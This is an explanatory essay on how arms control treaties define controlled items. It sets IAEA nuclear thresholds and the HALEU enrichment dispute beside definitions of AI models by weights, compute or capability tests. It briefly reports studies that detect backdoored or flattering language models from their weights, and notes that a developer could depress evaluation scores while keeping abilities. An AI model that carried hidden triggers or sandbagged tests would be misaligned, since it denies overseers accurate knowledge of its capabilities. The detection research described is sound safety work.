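# Defining what a treaty controls: nuclear material, chemicals and AI models

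## What must a treaty's definition of a controlled item do?

Arms control agreements set bans, limits or inspections for particular things, called controlled items. In nuclear and chemical agreements these are materials, such as plutonium or nerve agents, and recent proposals would extend such controls to dangerous AI models. The definition of a controlled item determines what governments must declare, what inspectors may examine and what counts as a breach.

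An inspector who visits a plutonium store can weigh a container and then hold a gamma ray detector to it. Plutonium has several isotopes, which are forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons. Each isotope emits gamma rays of different energies, so the readings show which isotopes the container holds and in what proportions. In a laboratory, a mass spectrometer can sort the atoms of a tiny sample by mass. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes these methods in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*. An inspector can use the mass and isotopes to judge whether the material could go into a bomb, without anyone having to build one.

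An AI model is also a file that an inspector can examine. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside the model. A large language model has billions of them. The inspector can count the weights and check that two copies of the file match, but reading them does not show whether the model can break into a bank's computers or help a novice make a nerve agent. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, many properties of leading models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, and current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything about them to another party.

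Researchers have recently had some success using AI models to read other models' weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the raw weights of four small networks that play video games. Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the team trained a network on Whac-A-Mole, Astra recognized that game too, from the layout of the nine holes, but mistook whacking a mole for an action the player avoids. The team then trained a small language model to produce gibberish after a trigger word and asked Astra to tell it apart from a clean one. Astra succeeded in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were included throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they were added afterwards, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. It never found the trigger or described the bad behavior.

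Other results support this. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that in the study Goworek and colleagues were replicating, Astra scored 0 out of 4 when it had to spot a flattering language model from its weights alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on photographs of animals. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, did better at detecting hidden tampering by training a language model for the task, but the networks they tested had only about 2,000 weights. For now, anyone who wants to know what a large model can do has to run and test it.

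### Terms from the two fields

Fissile material consists of isotopes whose nuclei split when neutrons of any energy strike them, including slow ones. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile. Uranium-238, which makes up about 99.3% of natural uranium, is not, because only fast neutrons can split it. Enrichment means both the percentage of uranium-235 in a quantity of uranium and the process of raising that percentage from the natural 0.7%.

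*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition of "AI model" after a search covering 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It defines a model as its trained weights plus its architecture, which specifies how a computer uses those weights. The chat window, the operator's standing instructions and any filter on dangerous requests belong to the larger AI system built around the model. The distinction matters for a treaty because a developer can remove a filter without changing the model.

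Training sets a model's weights. A computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training is further training after that stage, for instance on worked examples from one subject or by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. It usually uses less computation than the first stage, but it has been a growing source of new ability since early 2025.

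FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips.

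A capability evaluation is a test of what a trained model can do. For example, testers might give the model software with known security holes and count how many it finds.

### Four ways to define a controlled item

A treaty can define an item by its composition. The IAEA, for example, defines high enriched uranium as uranium that contains 20% or more uranium-235 by weight. Anyone with a sample and the right instrument can apply this definition, whatever the owner's intentions. Rules of this kind often also specify an amount, as the IAEA does with its "significant quantities" of nuclear material.

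A treaty can define a controlled item by the purpose for which its owner holds it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Two identical drums of a chemical can therefore have different legal status if one is kept for manufacturing and the other for use as a weapon.

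A treaty can also define an item by tested capability. For example, it might ban any AI model that, in an agreed test, breaks into a protected computer network without human help. The ban would apply whatever the model's size and however its developers built it. But someone has to design the test, and the parties have to agree on what counts as a pass.

The remaining option is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property a rule is meant to address. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The computation is harmless in itself, but lawmakers count it because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Drafts of AI treaties use compute thresholds for the same reason.

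These four kinds overlap with a scheme that the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposes in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). He argues that lawmakers should avoid the term "artificial intelligence" when they set the scope of a rule, because it covers both chess programs and medical software. He suggests naming the sources of risk instead: how developers make a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. Composition has no obvious place in that scheme. An AI model's composition is its weights and architecture, but the experiments above show that nobody can yet judge from these how dangerous a model is.

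Drafters can also combine these kinds of definition. Schuett gives the example of a rule that covers facial recognition systems (a use) only if police forces operate them (a narrower use) and developers built them with a particular training method. Heim and Koessler favor using a compute threshold first to identify the models that deserve attention, then capability evaluations to help determine what their developers must do.

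### Five tests of a definition

Schuett derives his requirements for a legal definition from general principles of European and American law, such as the principle that people must be able to tell what a rule requires of them. Heim and Koessler instead start with training compute and list the features that make it useful to a regulator. Five questions cover most of these requirements and features.

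1. Does the definition track the harm? Whatever the rule measures should rise and fall with the danger. In the case of training compute the connection has several links: more compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler regard every link as imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

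2. Can it be measured? Schuett separates two demands here. A definition should give a clear yes or no in each case, and finding the answer should take little effort. Between rival states there is a further difficulty, because each side wants to check the other's figures without giving up its own secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers compute easier to check than most properties of AI, since large training runs need large data centers. But it also reports that experts disagree widely about checks built into the chips themselves: the optimists expect to have them in production within two years, and the pessimists think they will never work well enough between states.

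3. Can governments apply it before the harm exists? An inspector can measure enrichment while the uranium is still in a storage cylinder. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, before training starts. A capability evaluation needs at least a partly trained model to work on, and by then somebody may have copied the weights. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights.

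4. Is it hard to dodge? This question concerns people who want to stay outside the rule and keep the dangerous thing. With a given training method, Heim and Koessler argue, a developer who cuts the compute also gets a weaker model, so there is little to gain. A score on a particular test is easier to manipulate, because a developer may be able to lower it and leave the model's real abilities almost intact.

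5. Does it stay valid over time? The nucleus of uranium-235 will behave in the same way a century from now. Training methods improve, and each improvement lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler treat this separately from dodging, since it happens even if every developer is honest. For lawmakers, Sun and colleagues recommend a stable outer definition in the law itself, with the details in guidance or technical standards that officials can revise more easily.

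The requirements for a definition can conflict. Schuett notes that a broad description of a training method will survive more technical change than a narrow one, but will be less precise. Heim and Koessler see a similar trade-off, because the quantities that track risk most closely, such as capability, are much harder to measure than compute.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition that tracks harm imperfectly will be over-inclusive (covering things the rule had no reason to control), under-inclusive (missing things the rule was meant to catch), or both.

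Suppose a town wants to ban dangerous dogs. Ten of its 100 dogs are dangerous, but the council has no quick way to tell which. Since the dangerous ones are mostly large, the council bans every dog above a certain weight. The result depends on the weight it chooses.

| Weight limit | Dogs banned | Harmless dogs banned (over-inclusion) | Dangerous dogs missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 6 | 1 | 5 |
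| 30 kg | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 kg | 45 | 35 | 0 |

A lower weight limit covers more of the dangerous dogs but also many more harmless ones. No weight limit can avoid both mistakes, because weight doesn't determine whether a dog is dangerous. The council could hire a trainer to test each dog's temperament, which would probably sort them better, but that would cost more and the trainer could not tell much about a puppy.

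A compute threshold involves the same choice. Heim and Koessler point out that a low threshold may cover models that pose little danger, while a high one may miss dangerous models. They add that nobody knows with much confidence how risky a model trained on a given amount of compute will be.

How much each mistake matters depends on what the rule requires. If owners of heavy dogs only have to register them, the owners of the 35 harmless dogs in the bottom row fill in a form and pay a small fee, so the council can set a low limit. If heavy dogs must leave town, the effect on those 35 is a serious objection to the rule. Heim and Koessler likewise conclude that a crude measure of AI should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. An outright ban is about the strictest duty possible, so a treaty that bases one on a proxy has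 to take particular care over which items the proxy misclassifies.

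## Which nuclear numbers does physics fix?

Nuclear inspectors can measure the properties that make a material dangerous, but physics fixes only some of the figures in nuclear agreements. It determines how much uranium-235 is needed to sustain a chain reaction under stated conditions. The amounts that govern inspectors' work, such as 8 kg of plutonium, also depend on judgments about what someone could do with diverted material and how quickly.

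### Why a critical mass exists

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually releases two or three new neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. The chain reaction continues only if enough of them do. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, and nuclei absorb others without splitting.

Physicists describe this competition with a ratio called the effective multiplication factor, or k. An IAEA training text defines it for one generation of neutrons:

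k = neutrons produced ÷ (neutrons absorbed + neutrons leaked)

The absorbed neutrons include those that cause fission, since fission uses them up too. Over ten generations, a population of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to about 350 if k is 0.9 and grows to about 2,600 if k is 1.1. If k is exactly 1, the population holds steady and the material is critical.

The size of the piece matters because fission happens throughout its volume, while neutrons escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times as much uranium but only four times as much surface, so a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus before it gets out. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. As the sphere grows, k rises, and the critical mass is the mass at which k reaches 1. The critical mass also depends on shape, density and surroundings, so a published figure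 applies only under its stated conditions, most often a bare metal sphere.

### Constants of nature

To calculate k for a bare sphere, you need to know how many neutrons a fission releases on average, how fast they travel, and how likely a nucleus is to split, absorb a neutron or deflect it. Physicists express these probabilities as "cross sections", as if each nucleus were a target of a certain area. All these numbers are properties of the nucleus, so research cannot change them.

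Estimates of the constants have changed a great deal, though. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) traces how physicists measured them in the 1940s. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated a critical mass of 0.6 kg for uranium-235. The correct figure for a bare sphere of the pure isotope is 46 kg. Their figure was too low mainly because they used a fission cross section about eight times too large. The uncertainties in such data often exceeded 25 to 50% at the start of the Manhattan Project and were often below 5 to 10% by 1945.

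Later experiments make a surprise on that scale unlikely. In the early 1950s Los Alamos assembled a bare sphere of uranium, about 94% of it uranium-235, and named it Lady Godiva. Hutchinson, Goda and colleagues, also at Los Alamos, describe it as the main experiment for checking uranium-235 data over the past seven decades. In *What If Lady Godiva Was Wrong?*, Bess, Briggs and Marshall (2013) asked whether one experiment should be relied on so heavily. They took 41 other experiments with bare, highly enriched uranium, 37 of them American and four Russian, and compared the measured k of each with the value calculated using standard data and software.

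All but one of the predictions were slightly low. The largest gap was 1.18% and the average was about 0.35%. Bess and colleagues concluded that Lady Godiva looked anomalous beside the other experiments and that its true uncertainty was probably about 0.2%, twice the published figure. According to their paper, adding 0.3% more uranium to the outside of the sphere changes k by about 0.09%, so an average gap of 0.35% corresponds roughly to a little over 1% of the mass, or about half a kilogram in 46. The European Nuclear Society's *critical mass* table lists 46.7 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235, compared with Chadwick's 46 kg.

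### Significant quantities

IAEA inspectors do not use critical masses as their alarm levels. They use significant quantities, or SQs. The IAEA defines an SQ as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot exclude the possibility that somebody could make a nuclear explosive device. Its 2022 Glossary gives these values:

| Material | One significant quantity | Category |
|---|---|---|
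| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | Direct-use |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | Direct-use |
| High enriched uranium (HEU), 20% uranium-235 or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct-use |
| Low enriched uranium (LEU), below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Indirect-use |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Indirect-use |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | Indirect-use |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | Indirect-use |

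Depleted uranium has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, usually because an enrichment plant has removed some or a reactor has used some up. Thorium is a separate element that reactors can turn into uranium-233.

For enriched uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235, so one SQ of HEU is about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment but 125 kg at 20%. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). At 5%, one SQ is 1.5 tonnes, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. The SQ for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which contains nearly the same amount, about 70 kg.

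For plutonium, the IAEA counts the whole element, so one significant quantity (SQ) is 8 kg for both weapons-grade and reactor-grade material. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes weapons-grade plutonium as more than 93% plutonium-239 and reactor-grade plutonium as roughly 76%.

The IAEA warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 becomes critical at 46 kg, while an SQ of HEU contains only 25 kg of the isotope. An inspectorate that set its alarm level at 46 kg would not react if 40 kg, or 1.6 SQs, disappeared. The bare sphere is a reference case, and the critical mass can be lower under other conditions. An SQ also includes an allowance for material unavoidably lost during conversion and shaping, and these losses are unrelated to neutron physics.

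Two other common misreadings describe the SQ as the approximate amount of material in one bomb or as the minimum amount a bomb needs. Moore (2025) objects to both in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The IAEA's definition is more cautious because it concerns what inspectors cannot rule out. Specialists dispute both the SQ values and the 20% line between LEU and HEU.

### Direct use, indirect use and time

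The IAEA calls material "direct-use" if somebody could make a nuclear explosive from it without transmuting it or enriching it further. Transmutation turns one isotope into another. In a reactor, for example, uranium-238 captures a neutron and decays in two steps to plutonium-239, and thorium-232 becomes uranium-233 in the same way. Inspectors therefore track thorium and depleted uranium, although neither could sustain an explosive chain reaction as it stands. Both are indirect-use materials, like natural uranium and LEU.

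Some direct-use material still needs processing before it can be used. The plutonium in spent reactor fuel, for example, counts as direct-use even though it is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, the fragments of split nuclei. The IAEA calls such material "irradiated" and expects it to take more time and effort to convert than unirradiated material.

It publishes estimates of that time for each form of material. They cover the conversion of the material into finished metal components, and they assume the worst about everything else: that the state has already built the factories it needs, tested the processes with harmless substitutes and made the non-nuclear parts. The estimates help determine how soon inspectors need to detect a diversion, meaning the removal of material from peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) set a target for each category:

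| Category | Estimated conversion time | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | One month |
| Irradiated direct-use | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Indirect-use | 3–12 months | One year |

These times depend partly on physics. Spent fuel is slow to process because it is so radioactive, and LEU has to go through an enrichment plant again. But the times are estimates of how fast engineers could work, and the targets match them only loosely. On the IAEA's own assumptions, a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the one-month target expired. The IAEA also allowed longer targets in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

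### How a quantity becomes an inspection schedule

The IAEA combines amounts and times in a two-part inspection goal for each facility. The quantity part requires inspectors to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more between two stocktakings. This covers slow theft, such as taking 700 g of plutonium a month, which would add up to more than an SQ in a year. The timeliness part covers the sudden removal of an SQ and requires checks at intervals during the year.

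Moore writes that if the IAEA cut the SQ for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, inspections would have to take place about twice as often. For example, if a plant separates 2 kg of plutonium a month and inspectors must return before a full SQ could have gone missing, an SQ of 8 kg allows four months between visits, or three visits a year. An SQ of 4 kg allows two months, or six visits a year.

That reasoning fits a plant where material builds up gradually. At a store that already holds hundreds of kilograms, a thief could take an SQ on any day, so the interval between visits depends on the detection target. If inspectors already come every month, a smaller SQ need not bring them more often, but they will have to check more containers each time. The IAEA gives a formula for the number:

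n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of containers, and β is the chance of missing a diversion that the inspectors will accept. D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to collect one SQ. Suppose a store has 150 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, so β is 0.1. If the SQ is 8 kg, D is 8 and they must measure 38 cans. Lowering the SQ to 4 kg reduces D to 4 and raises the number of cans they must measure to 66. The work at each visit rises by about three quarters, somewhat less than Moore's doubling.

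The debate over the SQ values is therefore partly about money. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded and a change in the values as politically charged among its member states. The 2022 Glossary has the same values as the 2001 edition, although people could have decided to change them, unlike the critical mass of uranium-235, which is fixed by physics.

The legal limits on inspections also mix measurement and convention. Many safeguards agreements base these limits on a unit called the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium at 5% counts as 2.5 effective kilograms and a tonne at 20% counts as 40. If neither a facility's stock nor its annual throughput exceeds five effective kilograms, it receives at most one routine inspection a year. Negotiators agreed on the squaring rule,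 but anyone who knows the weight and the enrichment can apply it and get the same result.

### The same sample, measured twice

Measuring the nuclear material in a whole plant is harder than measuring a sample. Powders and liquids stick to pipes and filters, and every weighing has a small error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel balances its accounts. If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, 1% is 8 kg, or one significant quantity (SQ). Inspectors also use cameras and seals, partly because accounts alone may not reveal a loss of that size.

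These problems mostly disappear for a single sample. The facility's operator reports a value, inspectors take their own sample, and the IAEA tests whether measurement error can explain any difference. The IAEA has laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria and also uses a network of approved laboratories in its member states. These laboratories calibrate their instruments with reference materials of certified composition, so a government that doubts a result can send part of the sample to another laboratory.

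Plutonium changes with age, but predictably. Its isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so less than a quarter of it remains after 30 years. A laboratory that knows the date of an earlier analysis can calculate what it should find today. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that it needs no correction on a human timescale. If a laboratory measured a uranium sample at 19% uranium-235 in 1980, another laboratory measuring it today will also report 19%, within a small error that each can state.

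## How much of the nuclear line is a choice?

The IAEA classes uranium as high enriched uranium (HEU), and counts it as direct-use material, once it contains 20% uranium-235. Somebody had to choose that threshold, because a weapon becomes gradually easier to make as the share of uranium-235 rises, with no abrupt change at 20%. Laboratories can agree that a sample contains 19% uranium-235, which makes it low enriched, but no measurement can show whether that is low enough to be safe.

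Physics does set a minimum enrichment level for uranium used in a bomb. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), puts it at about 6%. Below that level, no amount of uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so the fuel in ordinary power reactors can't be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it further. An American estimate from 1954 was about 5%, so the figure has changed little in seventy years, and the arguments are about how to treat uranium enriched above it.

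### The 1954 memorandum

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share material for peaceful uses, an initiative known as Atoms for Peace. His government wanted to export research reactors, partly because it hoped the buyers would later order American power stations. A National Security Council directive of August 1954 supported supplying fuel for these reactors if it was "of less than weapons grade". The directive gave no percentage, and the government had never officially decided on one.

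*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20% line to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Hafstad drew on information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and considered uranium enriched to 10% "safe in any quantity". If the risk of a weapon had been the only concern, 10% would have been the obvious limit.

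But reactors work better with richer fuel. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 93%, which the government did not intend to export. Hafstad calculated that a reactor using 20% fuel would need only 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than the American ones, and would not be much more expensive or much less useful. He did not rule out making a weapon from 20% uranium, but wrote that it would "require the utmost ingenuity".

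Hafstad therefore accepted uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% only if the total in any one country stayed under a cap, which became tighter as the enrichment rose. Brown and Glaser describe the principle as ensuring that no foreign country received enough material for even one nuclear explosive. The 20% figure was a compromise between safety and reactor performance, and the cap was meant to make up for the lost safety.

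### How the percentage outlived the cap

The cap was based on Hafstad's assumption that most customers would want very small reactors and that most of the fuel could be enriched to 10% or less. He suggested an initial allocation of 100 kg of uranium-235, which he thought would supply between three and fifty reactors. But American companies sold several larger reactors, and many buyers chose the maximum enrichment of 20%. The fuel in one such reactor could use up most of a country's allowance, and spent fuel stored on the site added to the total. Countries with more than one facility, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded the cap.

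In 1958 the United States gave up the 20% limit too and began exporting weapon-grade uranium, though no new discovery about uranium had prompted this. Hafstad's cap would have left each country with too little of this fuel to run any research reactor in the megawatt range. By Brown and Glaser's count, American exports of HEU reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 and totaled almost 18 tons by 1978. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributes the change to the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to build alliances and together sent weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries without nuclear weapons.

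India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made proliferation an urgent problem again. The United States revived the 20% limit for new reactor exports, and in 1978 it started a program to develop fuels that would let existing research reactors stop using HEU. An international study led by the IAEA concluded in 1980 that limiting enrichment to 20% or less was a fully adequate barrier to use in weapons. Brown and Glaser found no sign that the American program ever considered restoring the cap. They also point out that the IAEA's later definitions do not quite fit the 1954 analysis, since the IAEA treats all uranium below 20% as indirect-use material, whereas Hafstad had thought uranium safe in any quantity only up to 10%.

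Security rules inside the United States also use the 20% limit, for reasons that are harder to trace. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report in *Science* that the AEC organized a new study in the mid-1960s and later exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20% from its security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation of civilian plants, adopted the same limit in 1979. The details remain classified, so Kemp and colleagues can only suggest why both agencies seemed to disregard the earlier findings. One possible reason is that research reactors held little fuel, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would steal from several at once. Another is that the industry representatives who shaped the AEC's approach expected future power reactors to run on plutonium, which is much more attractive for bombs and would have made 15% enriched uranium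 a minor concern. If this account is right, the American exemption rests partly on a mistaken forecast, because uranium turned out to be more plentiful than geologists had predicted and plutonium reactors never became the norm.

### Critics of the significant quantities

Significant quantities (SQs), the amounts on which the IAEA bases its inspections, also began as a best estimate. Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty commit the IAEA to the timely detection of diverted "significant quantities", but the IAEA document that sets out their terms does not define the amounts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the IAEA left this to an advisory group of technical experts, which worked on the problem for several years and submitted its numbers in 1977. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and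 evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. The IAEA then put them in its glossary, and inspectors still use SQs almost fifty years later.

Cochran belonged to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that had criticized the values in an earlier report. The NRDC argued that the SQs for plutonium and HEU had no valid technical basis and that the IAEA should cut them by a factor of about eight. Its own estimates of how much material a weapon needs depend heavily on the maker's technical capability. An inspectorate that expects an unskilled adversary can therefore tolerate larger losses of the same metal than one that expects a skilled adversary.

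The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore attributes the difference to what each body assumes about the adversary. But if a department with long experience of building nuclear weapons takes 4 kg seriously, it is hard to see how the IAEA can rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive from that amount.

The values may also be too high for some materials and too low for others. Moore cites a 2016 review by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, which compared the SQs with the categories national regulators use. They found that the current values could leave some materials with too little control and impose needlessly tight accounting on others. If they are right, the IAEA could improve its safeguards and save money by revising the whole list, whereas the NRDC's remedy is an across-the-board cut for plutonium and HEU.

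Lower SQs would mean more work for inspectors. In the store described earlier, with 150 cans of 1 kg each, an eightfold cut would raise the number of cans they must measure from 38 to 135, nearly the whole store. At a large plutonium plant, where measurement error can already reach 8 kg, accounting alone could not meet such a small target.

The governments that would have to agree to a change would also have to pay for it and accept more inspections. According to Cochran, limited resources and resistance from member countries already kept inspections less frequent than the IAEA's own goals required. Moore gives much the same account twenty years later. Cochran also raises a problem that smaller SQs would not solve. Even if inspectors discovered a diversion within the one-month target, the state would finish its weapon components before the IAEA's staff could write a report and get it through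 the Board of Governors to the UN Security Council.

Budgets and politics are reasons why the IAEA has kept the 8 kg figure, but they don't show that it is right. They would be just as strong if the technical case against it were overwhelming. Moore recommends only that, if a state could divert enough for a weapon without crossing the present SQ, governments should recognize the gap and keep judging whether the risk of leaving it open has become too great.

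### The dispute over HALEU

The 20% line is under more immediate pressure because industry now wants large amounts of uranium enriched to just below it. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is uranium enriched to between 10% and just under 20%. For decades it was rare and mostly went into research reactors. Many of the new power reactors now under development need it, and most designers favor 19.75%. *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* (Maize, 2025) gives two American examples. TerraPower's planned Natrium reactor will use fuel averaging 18.5%, and Oklo's Aurora reactor will use 19.75%. Designers would often like to go higher, since more uranium-235 almost always makes their job easier. They stop at 19.75% because governments discourage the use of HEU, which starts at 20% under a compromise from the 1950s.

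Kemp and colleagues think the practical limit for weapons lies well below 20%, and they want governments to restrict power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12%. They base this on the old finding and on a change in scale. A research reactor holds little HALEU, but a power reactor may hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms, so a single site could contain enough for a weapon. They also argue that controlling the material matters more than it used to, because the computer tools and information that help with weapon design have spread. In their view, a country that could legally stockpile and process this fuel would be only days from a bomb, and other governments would have almost no chance to intervene.

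If reactors go on using HALEU, a richer fuel, Kemp and colleagues want stronger security for it. International and American standards never place HALEU above security Category II, where the aim is to detect a theft early. Kemp and colleagues would put large amounts of it in Category I, where the aim is to prevent theft.

*On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Cosgrove and Read, 2024) replies that the article by Kemp and colleagues exaggerates the danger. Cosgrove and Read doubt that the simple formula behind the article's estimates is valid at such low enrichments. They also dispute its use of one of its main sources, J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos who testified to Congress in 1984. Kemp and colleagues cite Mark as confirming that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10%. Cosgrove and Read quote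 him more fully, as saying that one could imagine such a weapon on paper but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". Mark also warned against treating enrichment as black and white, and was willing to consider 50% fuel for research reactors. The criticism is fair, and it makes Mark weak support for any sharp line, including the one at 20%.

Cosgrove and Read's larger objection is that a limit should be set by weighing the risk of proliferation against the benefits of the technology, and that Kemp and colleagues hardly looked at the benefits. In their *Science* article, Kemp and colleagues give one sentence to the economic cost of a lower limit, which they call modest. Cosgrove and Read traced the reference for that sentence to a workshop on microreactors, which produce about 1 to 10 megawatts, compared with up to 1,600 for a large conventional plant. They argue that the finding has no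 bearing on bigger designs.

An enrichment limit of 10 or 12% would affect some reactors much more than others. Some designs use fuel made of tiny coated spheres that can survive the extreme temperatures of an accident. According to Cosgrove and Read, larger reactors of this type could run on fuel enriched to less than 10%, but smaller ones would not be viable at that level. Fast reactors, including Natrium, need more than 12% enrichment if they run on uranium. Under a lower limit, their developers would have to abandon them or switch to plutonium, and it is doubtful that more plutonium in circulation would make proliferation less likely. Cosgrove and Read add that governments already tolerate the weapons-usable plutonium in ordinary spent fuel because removing that risk would probably mean giving up uranium-fueled power altogether.

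The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, published an open letter against the *Science* article in September 2024. The society said that research reactors had used HALEU for more than sixty years without any evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about research reactors, but they never held much of it. The society also said that the international community had set the present definitions through the IAEA after carefully considering the risks at every level of enrichment. This is hard to accept, because the 20% line originated in an American export memo and came with a cap that was later forgotten.

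Its objection to the United States acting alone is stronger. Britain has said that it will subsidize HALEU production and France is looking into it, so an American enrichment limit of 12% would leave other suppliers free to sell fuel enriched to 19.75%. The society wants any change to go through the IAEA. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel responded in an exchange of letters in *Science* in January 2025, which Maize reports. They argued that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, that American studies had shaped international standards before, and that the present standards date from a time when only small quantities of HALEU existed.

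### The study that nobody has seen

Both sides agreed that experts with access to classified information should study the question. Kemp and colleagues asked Congress to order a review by the American weapons laboratories. They wanted an independent body to check the result, because the Department of Energy was spending billions of dollars on HALEU and had an interest in the answer. Cosgrove and Read thought a review reasonable, but objected that Kemp and colleagues had already said it should lead to a lower limit. The American Nuclear Society made the same complaint.

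The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons stockpile, responded on January 2, 2025. Its head, Jill Hruby, took neither side on the limit in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025). She said that the type of reactor and the quantity, form and enrichment of the fuel were all important factors. The NNSA was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Hruby also noted that the agency's existing work on HALEU was largely classified.

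Later that month the International Panel on Fissile Materials still expected the study to go ahead under the incoming Trump administration, while Maize wrote that the nuclear industry was pushing back against it. Since then, neither the NNSA nor the National Academies appears to have announced that the study has started, finished or been canceled. A 2026 National Academies webinar, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, covered new fuels and nonproliferation in general terms but was separate from the study. Meanwhile, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) that HALEU supply may fall short of near-term needs.

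Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and one of Kemp's co-authors, takes a different approach in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025). He proposes an amount of HALEU, measured by the uranium-235 it contains, above which operators would have to protect it much like HEU or plutonium. Reactors could still use 19.75% fuel, but the owners of large stocks would have to pay for more security. This resembles Hafstad's original scheme, in which the danger of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% depended on how much of it a country had. It would also spare the designs that Cosgrove and Read worry about, though the extra guards might be expensive for a small plant.

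In November 2025, Lyman wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about a newly declassified, nearly fifty-year-old document in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission commented on a State Department cable about uranium and IAEA safeguards. The article calls for an international review of small reactors that use HALEU. This is closer to the American Nuclear Society's position than the earlier exchange suggests, because the society had also wanted other countries involved in any change.

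### What a study could settle

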